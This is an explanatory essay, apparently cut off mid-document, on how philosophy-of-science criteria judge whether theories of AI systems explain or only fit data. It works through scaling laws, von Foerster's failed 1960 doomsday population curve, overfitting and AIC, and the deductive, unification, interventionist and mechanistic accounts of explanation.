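# How to judge whether a theory of AI systems explains: criteria from the philosophy of science, and the problem of extrapolating to new situations

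## Describing, predicting and explaining what AI systems do

A theory of AI systems is a set of general claims that imply statements about how AI systems behave, how training shapes them or how fast they improve. Some theories only summarise results from past systems. Others also predict new results, and a few explain why the results came out as they did. Philosophers of science have long tried to distinguish description, prediction and explanation, mostly in physics and biology. The distinction matters in AI because engineers can build systems that work without knowing why they work. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes a field that has advanced mainly through large experiments and rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), while explanations have lagged behind.

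Whether a theory explains matters most for forecasts of take-off, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Much of the literature calls this an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly how fast progress would be, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. Nobody has observed such a period, so anyone who forecasts one or rules one out is relying on a theory.

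### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as a stretch of text, passes them through many layers of simple operations, and produces numbers that encode an output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what defines such a system: the architecture (how the operations fit together), the data, an objective that scores performance, and a learning rule. Researchers usually call the score the loss, and a lower loss is better.

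Training repeats one step many times. The computer runs the network on some of the data, calculates the loss, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. The new parameters are θ − η∇L, where θ denotes the old parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to them, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Programmers write this rule, but training sets the final values of the parameters, so programmers can have a finished network without knowing how it works.

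A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss measures how badly it predicts the actual next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over a large body of test text. A loss of 1.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the right token, and a loss of 1.57 to about 21%. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions, but the losses discussed here are from before that further training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

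### Three questions about the same data

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into three tasks: describing what happened, predicting what will happen if conditions stay the same, and predicting what would happen if conditions were different, which it calls counterfactual prediction. In the paper's medical example, an earlier hospital stay may help predict death among patients with heart failure, but this does not mean that hospitals should stop admitting people. The prediction holds while hospitals admit patients as before, and it does not show what a different admissions policy would do.

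The same gap opens in a short table of language models. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained a family of seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on a common test text. They then fitted a scaling law, that is, an empirical formula linking loss to model size, data or training compute. With C for training compute, theirs reads

loss = 0.5066 + (5.984 × 10²² / C)^0.0737

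The table lists the family's three largest models and, in the bottom row, a model from a different family, Pythia. The last column gives the formula's result for each model's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (operations) | Measured loss | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 billion | 53 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 1.849 |
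| Cerebras-GPT | 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.704 | 1.687 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 | 1.580 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 | 1.690 |

The formula describes the Cerebras models well, coming within about 1% of each loss shown. Such a formula can also make predictions. Dey and colleagues fitted a similar one only to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and used it to estimate the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model. The measured loss was within 0.5% of their estimate. Because loss changes slowly as models grow, percentage errors make a forecast look somewhat better than it is. Still, using the 6.7-billion-parameter model's loss as the estimate would have given an error of about 8%.

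Others have since extrapolated much further with the same method. The Marin team, which publishes open models, fitted a scaling law to small runs and preregistered a forecast for a run of 10²³ operations. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was right to within 0.2% and took 300 times less compute than the large run. The team used one recipe throughout and changed only the scale.

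Suppose we want to predict the loss of a model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on several times as much text. The three Cerebras rows can't show how much size, text and compute each contribute, because every Cerebras model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three rose together. A relation between size and loss would fit the rows about as well as a relation between compute and loss. The two relations give different predictions only when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes, as it does with Pythia, which received about 107 tokens per parameter. For a model of Pythia's size, the size relation predicts a loss of about 1.83 and the compute relation predicts 1.690. The measured loss is 1.720, so the compute relation is much more accurate, though its prediction is still nearly 2% too low.

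Even this comparison is rough, because another team trained Pythia with other settings, and part of the difference may have nothing to do with the amount of text. Dey and colleagues think the comparison is fair, since both teams used the same text collection. They plotted the excess loss against tokens per parameter and found a smooth curve, so a formula for the changed condition does exist, but they needed data from that condition to find it.

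Researchers can answer the third question without having an explanation. Hernán and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can establish how much a treatment changes an outcome even when its mechanism is unknown. People who study neural networks are well placed to run such trials because they can retrain a model with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues even write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter and loss value, and that the difficulty is complexity. But retraining is possible only when someone can afford the second run. Otherwise, researchers have to base their answer on an account of what produces the data, and the quality of the answer depends on whether that account is correct. Philosophers disagree about what such an account must contain to count as an explanation.

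### Three levels of theory

A theory of AI can describe, predict or explain what a system does, and people can easily mistake success at one of these for success at another.

The broadest theories concern trends across models in loss, test scores or the length of tasks that systems can complete, as size, compute or calendar time increases. Scaling laws are the best-known example.

Others concern the training process. When researchers train a network by the plain rule given above, using all the data at every step, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. Above that value, each step would overshoot the minimum in that direction by more than the one before. Simon and colleagues report that theorists understand fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but less well why it rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues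 also expect a whole science of this kind and propose calling it "learning mechanics".

The narrowest theories are about how one trained model works. They come from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations found inside it. For example, researchers have claimed that small networks learn a specific algorithm for modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face).

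Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each to help the other. Nguyen is less optimistic about how the levels fit together. He argues that in a mature science, researchers usually know whether a question is about atoms or cells, whereas in deep learning it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. For now the levels remain largely unconnected. Scaling laws predict loss very well, but Simon and colleagues concede that nobody knows why loss falls in this regular way or what sets the rate. A full account of one model's inner workings would also not be enough to predict the loss of a model ten times larger.

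Theories of take-off belong with the trends across models because they concern how fast successive systems improve. They also include a claim about how the work of one AI system contributes to the next.

### Regimes, and where take-off lies

A regime is the range of conditions within which a relation has been observed to hold. The regime of the Cerebras formula runs from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, with one architecture, one text collection and about 20 tokens per parameter. Interpolation means applying the relation inside that range. For example, the formula gives a loss of about 1.75 for a model of the same family trained with 3 × 10²¹ operations, an amount of compute between two rows of the table. Extrapolation means applying the relation outside the range. Dey and colleagues extrapolated when they calculated the loss a Cerebras model would reach with the compute of GPT-NeoX,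 a 20-billion-parameter model that another group had trained. They calculated a loss of about 1.50 but did not train the model to check.

One can leave a regime by extending a quantity that already varied, as Marin did with compute, or by changing something that was fixed, as the Pythia row does with text per parameter. Either way, a formula that fits well inside the regime may fail outside it. At a billion operations or fewer, the Cerebras formula gives a loss above 10.8, which is worse than that of a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nobody would use the formula there, but nothing in it shows where it stops being usable. Standard confidence intervals are of limited help because they assume the formula has the right shape. In a simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that these intervals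 were too narrow at compute levels beyond the fitted runs.

Some theories in physics extrapolate reliably to distant regimes. Nguyen's example is gravity, which works the same way at the Earth's surface as it does for the Moon. He finds few theories in deep learning that do this, but he counts scaling laws among them.

A take-off would leave the observed regime in both ways at once. All the records of AI progress come from years in which people did most of the research, while companies kept adding staff and computing hardware. In a take-off, AI systems would do the research, and each new system would enlarge the workforce that builds its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.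 They also cite tentative extrapolations on which AI systems will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations answer the second question, since they assume that the recent trend continues. Whether the trend would steepen once AI systems do the research is a case of the third question, and there is no earlier take-off to use as evidence.

The change may already be under way, but a take-off would not simply be more of the same. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats some version of the feedback loop as already operating, but for a take-off it requires the loop to accelerate progress even with no growth in compute or in the number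 of human researchers. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Data from below the threshold constrain the outcome only loosely, because an influence too small to notice early on can dominate later. Ord gives the standard example of growth that looks exponential at first, then levels off as a limiting factor that was negligible at the start becomes important. A feedback that speeds up progress could stay hidden in early data in the same way. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how research by AI systems would be affected by scarce compute, ideas that get harder to find and tasks that are hard to automate. Even measurement of the present is at an early stage. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research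 and no clear idea of which data would measure the loop.

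## Why a curve that fits well may explain nothing

Researchers once extrapolated an accelerating trend in world population, and enough time has passed to check the result. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any they suspected of merely copying another. They used least squares, a method that sets the free numbers in a formula so as to make the squared errors as small as possible, and obtained

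N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula missed the estimates by about 7% on average (as a root mean square).

This curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until 2026.87, whereas every doubling on an exponential curve takes the same number of years. From 1960, with 67 years left, the population would double in about 34 years and again in about 17 more, and it would become infinite late in 2026.

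The authors gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion. The fit was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so it could not have identified a specific day. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the day was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and he probably chose it as a joke.

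The table compares the curve with the actual population. The actual figures for 1960, 1993 and 2020 are rounded United Nations estimates, and the others come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
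| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 20% |

Von Foerster's forecast did well for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), found that it was for a time more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, including in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population began to lag behind it around 1993. As late as 1987, *Science* published Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to the list in his *Papers on World Population*.

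The close agreement in 1993 is misleading, though. From 1960 to 1974 the population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the formula predicted, and rose well above the curve. Growth then slowed while the curve kept steepening. In 1993 the formula predicted growth of 2.9% a year, about twice the actual rate. The predicted population was almost exactly right that year only because the two lines were crossing. Anyone who compared only the totals would have seen the forecast improve between 1974 and 1993.

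The fit to the distant past is also less secure than the 7% suggests, because early population figures are estimates. The series in DeLong (1998) has 170 million people in the year 1, while the formula gives about 95 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted newer data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was at first exponential and very slow, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If he is right, population did not follow a single relation over the two millennia behind the doomsday curve, even before the curve failed.

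### What broke the feedback

Von Foerster and his co-authors had a reason for choosing a hyperbola. They began with the simplest equation for a population, dN/dt = aN, where dN/dt is the number of people added per year and a is the growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that the growth rate falls as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This gives an S-shaped curve that levels off, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

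The authors supposed that people are different because they can communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so a should rise with N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), which turns the equation into

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola with exponent k. Fitting it to the data then gave k = 0.990, the date, and the constant in the numerator.

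So the work was more than curve fitting, because the form of the curve came from a claim about what drives population growth. But the authors' only evidence for that claim was the fit. They did not measure communication, technology or births separately, and anything else that made the growth rate rise in proportion to the population would have produced the same curve.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out a more specific mechanism. As Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, puts it, the model combines two ideas. More people have more ideas, and in a poor agricultural world technology limits how many people can live. In the simplest version, technology A improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because one person's invention can serve everybody:

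growth rate of A = gN

where g is a constant. Total output is A·N^α, with α below 1, because additional workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore A·N^(α − 1). Whenever an invention lifts it above subsistence, the population grows until output per person is back where it was. This makes N proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), so N grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A:

growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

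This is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1, close to the fitted 0.990. According to DeLong, Kremer calculated that growth had indeed been roughly proportional to population up to 1950.

Kremer also tested a consequence that doesn't follow from the curve alone. If more people produce more ideas, then among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people should have advanced faster. Kremer reports that they did, in both technology and population. The test is modest because there are few such societies to compare, but it adds evidence beyond the world totals that any hyperbola would fit.

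The model also shows which conditions must hold for the acceleration to continue. One is that better technology keeps leading to more people. It no longer does so at the old rate, although more people may well still produce more ideas. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the population boom happened because more children survived, thanks to better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs, and not because people had many more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Dalkhat Ediev, another demographer, adds in Tiroler Tageszeitung that people almost everywhere tell surveys they want about two children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

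Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, and that nobody knew it at the time.

It is hard to say how far the failed date counts against the authors. They wrote that the population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had for two millennia, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes the article as so deadpan that readers could not tell whether it was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. But a forecast that assumes continued growth gives little help to someone who wants to know whether growth will continue.

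Von Foerster and colleagues made one claim with fewer conditions. Because the population had stayed near the curve through several technological revolutions, they were confident that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. So far they have been broadly right. Their idea of what drove growth was partly sound, but the forecast failed because a link they had not examined did not hold.

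The economist Javier Birchenall reached a similar verdict in *Science* in 2026, as Tiroler Tageszeitung reports. He considers the mathematics correct and credits von Foerster with recognising the importance of accelerating growth, but thinks von Foerster mistook a passing demographic change for a timeless law. He thinks the same mistake is possible with falling birth rates, and illustrates this with a parody forecast that applies Japan's present rate of natural decline to the whole planet until nobody is left. He extends the warning to AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that hyperbolic growth has returned there as a hypothesis about software. Ediev says nobody could have expected von Foerster's model to work as a forecast, but thinks its long agreement with the data may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge.

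### Many curves through the same points

A forecaster in 1950 could have drawn very different curves through the same population figures. The first four rows of the next table give figures from DeLong's series. An exponential fitted to them by least squares (on the logarithms) grows by 0.63% a year. A hyperbola fitted in the same way, with its exponent set to 1, becomes infinite in mid-2032. The last column is a cubic, a formula containing t³, whose four free numbers let it pass through all four points exactly. The fits don't use the figures in the bottom three rows. Populations are in billions.

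| Year | Population | Exponential | Hyperbola | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1850 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 1900 | 1.8 | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 2.50 |
| 1000 | 0.265 | 0.006 | 0.21 | 108 |
| 1998 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 3.5 |

On the four fitted points, the exponential is off by about 5% on average and the hyperbola by about 6%, so the fit gives little reason to choose between them. By 2022 the hyperbola is more than five times as high as the exponential, and the actual population lies between them, far from both.

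More data can rule some curves out. The exponential implies that about six million people were alive in the year 1000, and the cubic implies an absurd 108 billion. The hyperbola is about 20% too low for that year, which is respectable for a curve fitted only to data from 1750 onwards. Someone in 1950 who checked all three against the longer record would have had good reason to choose the hyperbola. It would have been nearly right about 1998, but would have overestimated the population in 2022 by more than 12 billion.

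No finite amount of data removes the difficulty. Suppose a curve f(t) passes through the data at times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. Then the curve

f(t) + c(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

passes through them as well, whatever the value of c, because the added part is zero at every one of those times. Between and beyond the points it can take almost any value.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald found to be green before that date is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

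Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived because we start with "green" and "blue" and so need to mention a date to define it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, and would find our words contrived. Logic alone doesn't settle which words to use for predictions. Goodman proposed preferring words with a long record of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. This describes fairly well what people do, but it is less clear why a word's history should make the next prediction that uses it true.

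The grue problem also arises in population forecasting. Take the rule "the population follows the hyperbola until the 1960s and then bends away from it". In 1960 every available estimate supported this rule as strongly as it supported the plain hyperbola. The rule looks contrived, and a forecaster who valued only fit and neatness would have rejected it, but it turned out to be much closer to the truth. Justifying it required knowledge of births and deaths. Spears says that population specialists already understood that hyperbolic growth would not continue.

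### What an extra parameter costs

The cubic also shows a more common problem, which statisticians call overfitting. Data usually contain errors and accidents along with any regular pattern. A formula with more free numbers, or parameters, can follow the data more closely, but it then follows some of the accidents too, and new data won't repeat them. The cubic fits its four points exactly but has the largest error in the table for the year 1000.

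In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit. He measured fit by the likelihood L, the probability that a formula gives to the data once its parameters have their best-fitting values (for continuous measurements it is a probability density). Fitting k parameters raises the logarithm of the likelihood on the old data by about k/2 above what the ideal parameter values would score, since the fit has absorbed some of the accidents. On new data the same distortion lowers the score by about k/2. Fit to the old data therefore overstates fit to new data by about k in total. Subtracting k and, by convention, multiplying by −2 gives the Akaike information criterion:

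AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

The formula with the lower AIC should predict better. When errors follow a bell curve and there are n data points, an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it multiplies the sum of squared errors by less than e^(−2/n). For the 24 estimates behind the doomsday curve, an extra parameter would have to reduce that sum by at least 8%. The AIC relies on an approximation for samples with many more points than parameters, so it doesn't apply to the cubic, which has as many parameters as points.

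The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into the philosophy of science in 1994. Scientists prefer simple theories, but philosophers had struggled to justify this preference, since nature may be complicated. Forster and Sober argued that simplicity, measured by the number of adjustable parameters, matters because it affects how accurately a theory will predict. A simple family of curves may be false and still predict better than a complicated family that contains the truth, when there are too few data to estimate the extra parameters well. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the data came before or after someone proposed the formula, though other philosophers give more weight to advance predictions.

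The AIC can be applied to the doomsday curve itself. The published exponent is 0.990, with an error of 0.009. If that is one standard error, setting the exponent to exactly 1 would raise −2 ln L by only about (0.010/0.009)², or 1.2. It would also remove a parameter, which lowers the penalty term by 2. The simpler hyperbola, with an exponent of 1, would therefore have an AIC about 0.8 lower. But it also becomes infinite at a finite date, so the change does not repair the forecast.

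Akaike's result has this limitation because it assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old data and cover the same conditions. For population, that would mean a second, independent set of estimates for years between 0 and 1958, and the hyperbola might have fitted those very well. The criterion estimates how much of the fit is accidental, but not how the process itself will change. Other common safeguards have the same weakness. For example, when a formula is fitted to a random part of the data and tested on the rest, most of the test points lie among the points used for the fit.

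Von Foerster and colleagues tried a harder check by asking what people in earlier times could have predicted from the evidence they had. They estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was good to about 10 years, partly because it extended the data by only 4%. That is 4% in years, but over those years the population on the curve rises from under three billion to infinity. The imagined forecasts also all came from times when better survival still led to population growth. The curve applied only while that was true, and neither the year nor the size of the population shows when that would end.

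The authors did notice that their formula has a limit when run backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although they cited 24 billion years as the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. This is a good reason to distrust the formula, because it concerns what drives the growth.

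Population growth has a limit, because a woman can bear only so many children, as Ediev points out, and a death rate can't fall below zero. Even with 50 births a year for every thousand people, a very high rate, and no deaths at all, a population grows by just 5% a year. The growth rate predicted by the formula passes 5% in about 2007, so a reader in 1960 could have worked out that the formula had to fail by then, without foreseeing any fall in birth rates.

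## What philosophers require of an explanation

The largest Cerebras model reached a loss of 1.572, and the model with 2.7 billion parameters reached 1.834. A researcher would probably explain the difference by saying, "The largest model's loss is lower because it was trained with more compute." The largest model received about 21 times as much compute, and the fitted formula gives both losses to within 1%. But the doomsday curve fitted its data too, so a good fit alone doesn't make the researcher's answer an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what does, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on this answer.

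### Derivation from laws

The modern debate began with an account that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. They held that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with the position of Mars. An astronomer can deduce the planet's later position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The model works best in cases like this, where the deduction shows that the planet had to be in that position.

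Hempel thought that we understand an event once we see that we should have expected it. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* therefore treats an explanation as a potential prediction. The same deduction of Mars's position is a prediction or an explanation depending on whether an astronomer makes it before or after the planet reaches that position.

The account needs a way to tell laws from accidents. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". The second may be true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to state the difference, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. Biologists explain a great deal with Mendel's law of segregation, even though it has known exceptions.

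A flagpole provides a more serious counterexample to Hempel's account. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres, and deducing that length from the pole's height explains it. We can also use the same law to deduce the height from the shadow, as 17.3 × tan 30° = 10. This second deduction also meets all of Hempel's conditions, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

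The scaling formula can be turned round in the same way. With L for loss and C for training compute, it becomes

C = 5.984 × 10²² / (L − 0.5066)^13.57

where 13.57 is 1/0.0737. A loss of 1.572 gives 2.5 × 10²² operations, and the 13-billion-parameter model actually took 2.3 × 10²². For the 2.7-billion-parameter model the result is 1.3 × 10²¹, against an actual 1.1 × 10²¹. These errors, between 10% and 20%, are larger than the errors in loss because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Still, the deduction is as good as the original in every respect that Hempel lists. If compute explains loss because we can deduce one from the other, then loss explains compute too.

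Hempel could avoid this result by rejecting both deductions, since a formula fitted to seven models is hardly a law of nature. But his account would then miss the plain difference between the claim about compute and its inverse.

### Unification

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1989 kept the idea that explanation involves deduction, and added the condition that a theory must derive many different phenomena from a few assumptions. Newton's theory is a good example, because the same laws cover falling objects and orbiting planets.

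Kitcher defined explanation in terms of argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and its patterns should also be stringent, meaning they restrict what can go in the blanks. A deduction explains if it follows a pattern in the best set.

He responds to the flagpole problem that we already derive the sizes of things from how they came into being and what has happened to them since. That pattern of derivation works for poles, mountains and stars, including objects that cast no shadow. Deriving sizes from shadows as well would add another pattern without giving us any new conclusions.

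The same reasoning rules out the inverted scaling formula, because it adds nothing when an engineer can calculate a training run's compute from its set-up. The Cerebras models and Pythia all took roughly seven operations per parameter per token, so multiplying seven by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a good estimate. For Pythia, the estimate is 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, close to the actual 6.1 × 10²¹, while the inverted formula gives only 4.3 × 10²¹. The engineer's method also works for runs that crashed before anyone measured the loss that the inverted formula needs.

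Barnes objected in 1992 that the method fails for the solar system. Newton's laws let an astronomer deduce the planets' future positions from their present ones, and the present positions from the future ones. Both patterns of deduction use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, and they yield equally many conclusions, yet we normally take only the first to explain. One could reply that in fundamental physics neither deduction explains better than the other. Kitcher did not give this reply, because he hoped to derive our ordinary judgments about causes from unification.

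The objection also applies to the scaling formula by itself. Deriving loss from compute unifies a list of losses and compute figures no better than deriving compute from loss. We can rule out the second derivation only by using what we know about how engineers set up a training run, and that looks like knowledge of causes.

### Interventions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from causes. His example is a long straight wire with an electric charge spread evenly along it. The field around the wire has the strength

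E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A textbook deduces this from a law of nature, as Hempel would want. Woodward draws attention to what else the equation can do. It shows how the field would change if the wire carried twice the charge or if we measured at twice the distance, and the same method gives the field of a wire bent into a circle. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward calls these "what if things had been different" questions and thinks that answering a range of them is enough for an explanation.

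The questions need careful reading. A falling barometer usually comes before a storm, so we might say that if the barometer hadn't fallen, the storm wouldn't have come. But a drop in air pressure causes both, and turning the needle by hand won't stop a storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention. To test whether Y depends on X, an intervention has to meet three conditions:

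1. It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
3. It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

A natural event can meet these conditions as well as an experimenter's action can. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it still holds under at least some interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is not invariant, because putting another kind of coin in my pocket won't turn it into a dime.

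This account works best in fields with few laws. An equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser can explain why one plant is taller than its neighbour, even if the equation fails for other species or in a flood. It only has to keep holding when someone changes the amount of water within some range. A fitted formula that holds only in a limited regime can pass this test, though many such formulas do not.

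The inverse of the scaling formula, which gives training compute as a function of loss, fails this requirement. If an engineer overwrites some of a finished model's parameters with random numbers, the loss goes up but the number of operations used in training stays the same, so compute doesn't depend on loss.

One complication is that developers may choose a target loss and invert the formula to decide how much compute to buy. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar point with a story about a man who built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would fall on a certain terrace. He concluded that the direction of explanation depends on the context of the question. The usual reply is that the man's wish, which came before the shadow, explains the tower's height. Similarly, the target loss, rather than the loss measured after training, explains how much compute the developers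 bought.

The original claim also has a weakness under Woodward's test. A programmer could double the training compute without changing the loss by having the computer do every multiplication twice and discard the copy. The Cerebras team varied the size of the model and the amount of text, and compute rose as a result. "More compute" explains the lower loss only as shorthand for "a larger model and more text", and the shorthand fails when someone uses compute in an unusual way.

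Critics can point out that the three conditions already mention causes, so the account can't explain what causation is. Woodward accepts this but denies that it makes the test useless. To find out whether X causes Y, we need to know about Y's other causes and about whatever changed X, and we can know those things without already knowing whether X causes Y. Every causal test does, however, rely on other causal claims. The comparison of Cerebras-GPT with Pythia, for instance, relied on the claim that other differences between the teams' methods hardly mattered.

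### Mechanisms

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. A trial can show that a drug works without showing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the nerve impulse as an example of a mechanism. Biologists explain it by describing the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. The account suits biology, where this kind of explanation is common and strict laws are rare.

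By this standard, "more compute" is like the result of the drug trial. Researchers can describe part of the mechanism. More text means more training steps on different examples, and a larger network can represent more of the patterns in the text. This gives a reason to expect the loss to fall, but not to expect this particular curve. Craver calls an account with such gaps a "mechanism sketch".

The mechanism shows why the final loss does not explain the number of operations. Training changes the parameters, which determine the final loss. Programs calculate the loss during training, but in a run of fixed length they use it to adjust the parameters, not to decide how many operations to perform.

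Philosophers disagree about how much detail the description of a mechanism needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close, but did not describe the molecules that open and close them. Craver considers it incomplete for that reason. His critics reply that leaving details out can improve an explanation. Suppose a gas expands into a larger container, and we want to know why it settles at a certain pressure. A record of how each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules moved would omit the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies thinking that more detail is always better, and accepts that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out.

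Neural networks make the dispute concrete, since we could in principle record every operation in a training run. That record would contain the whole mechanism, but it would not show why a second run with different random starting values ends at almost the same loss. Michael Strevens decides what an explanation should keep by starting with all the physical influences on an event and removing every detail that makes no difference to whether the event happens. To explain why a window broke, for example, we can leave out whatever affected only the shapes of the pieces.

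### Explanations that are hard to vary

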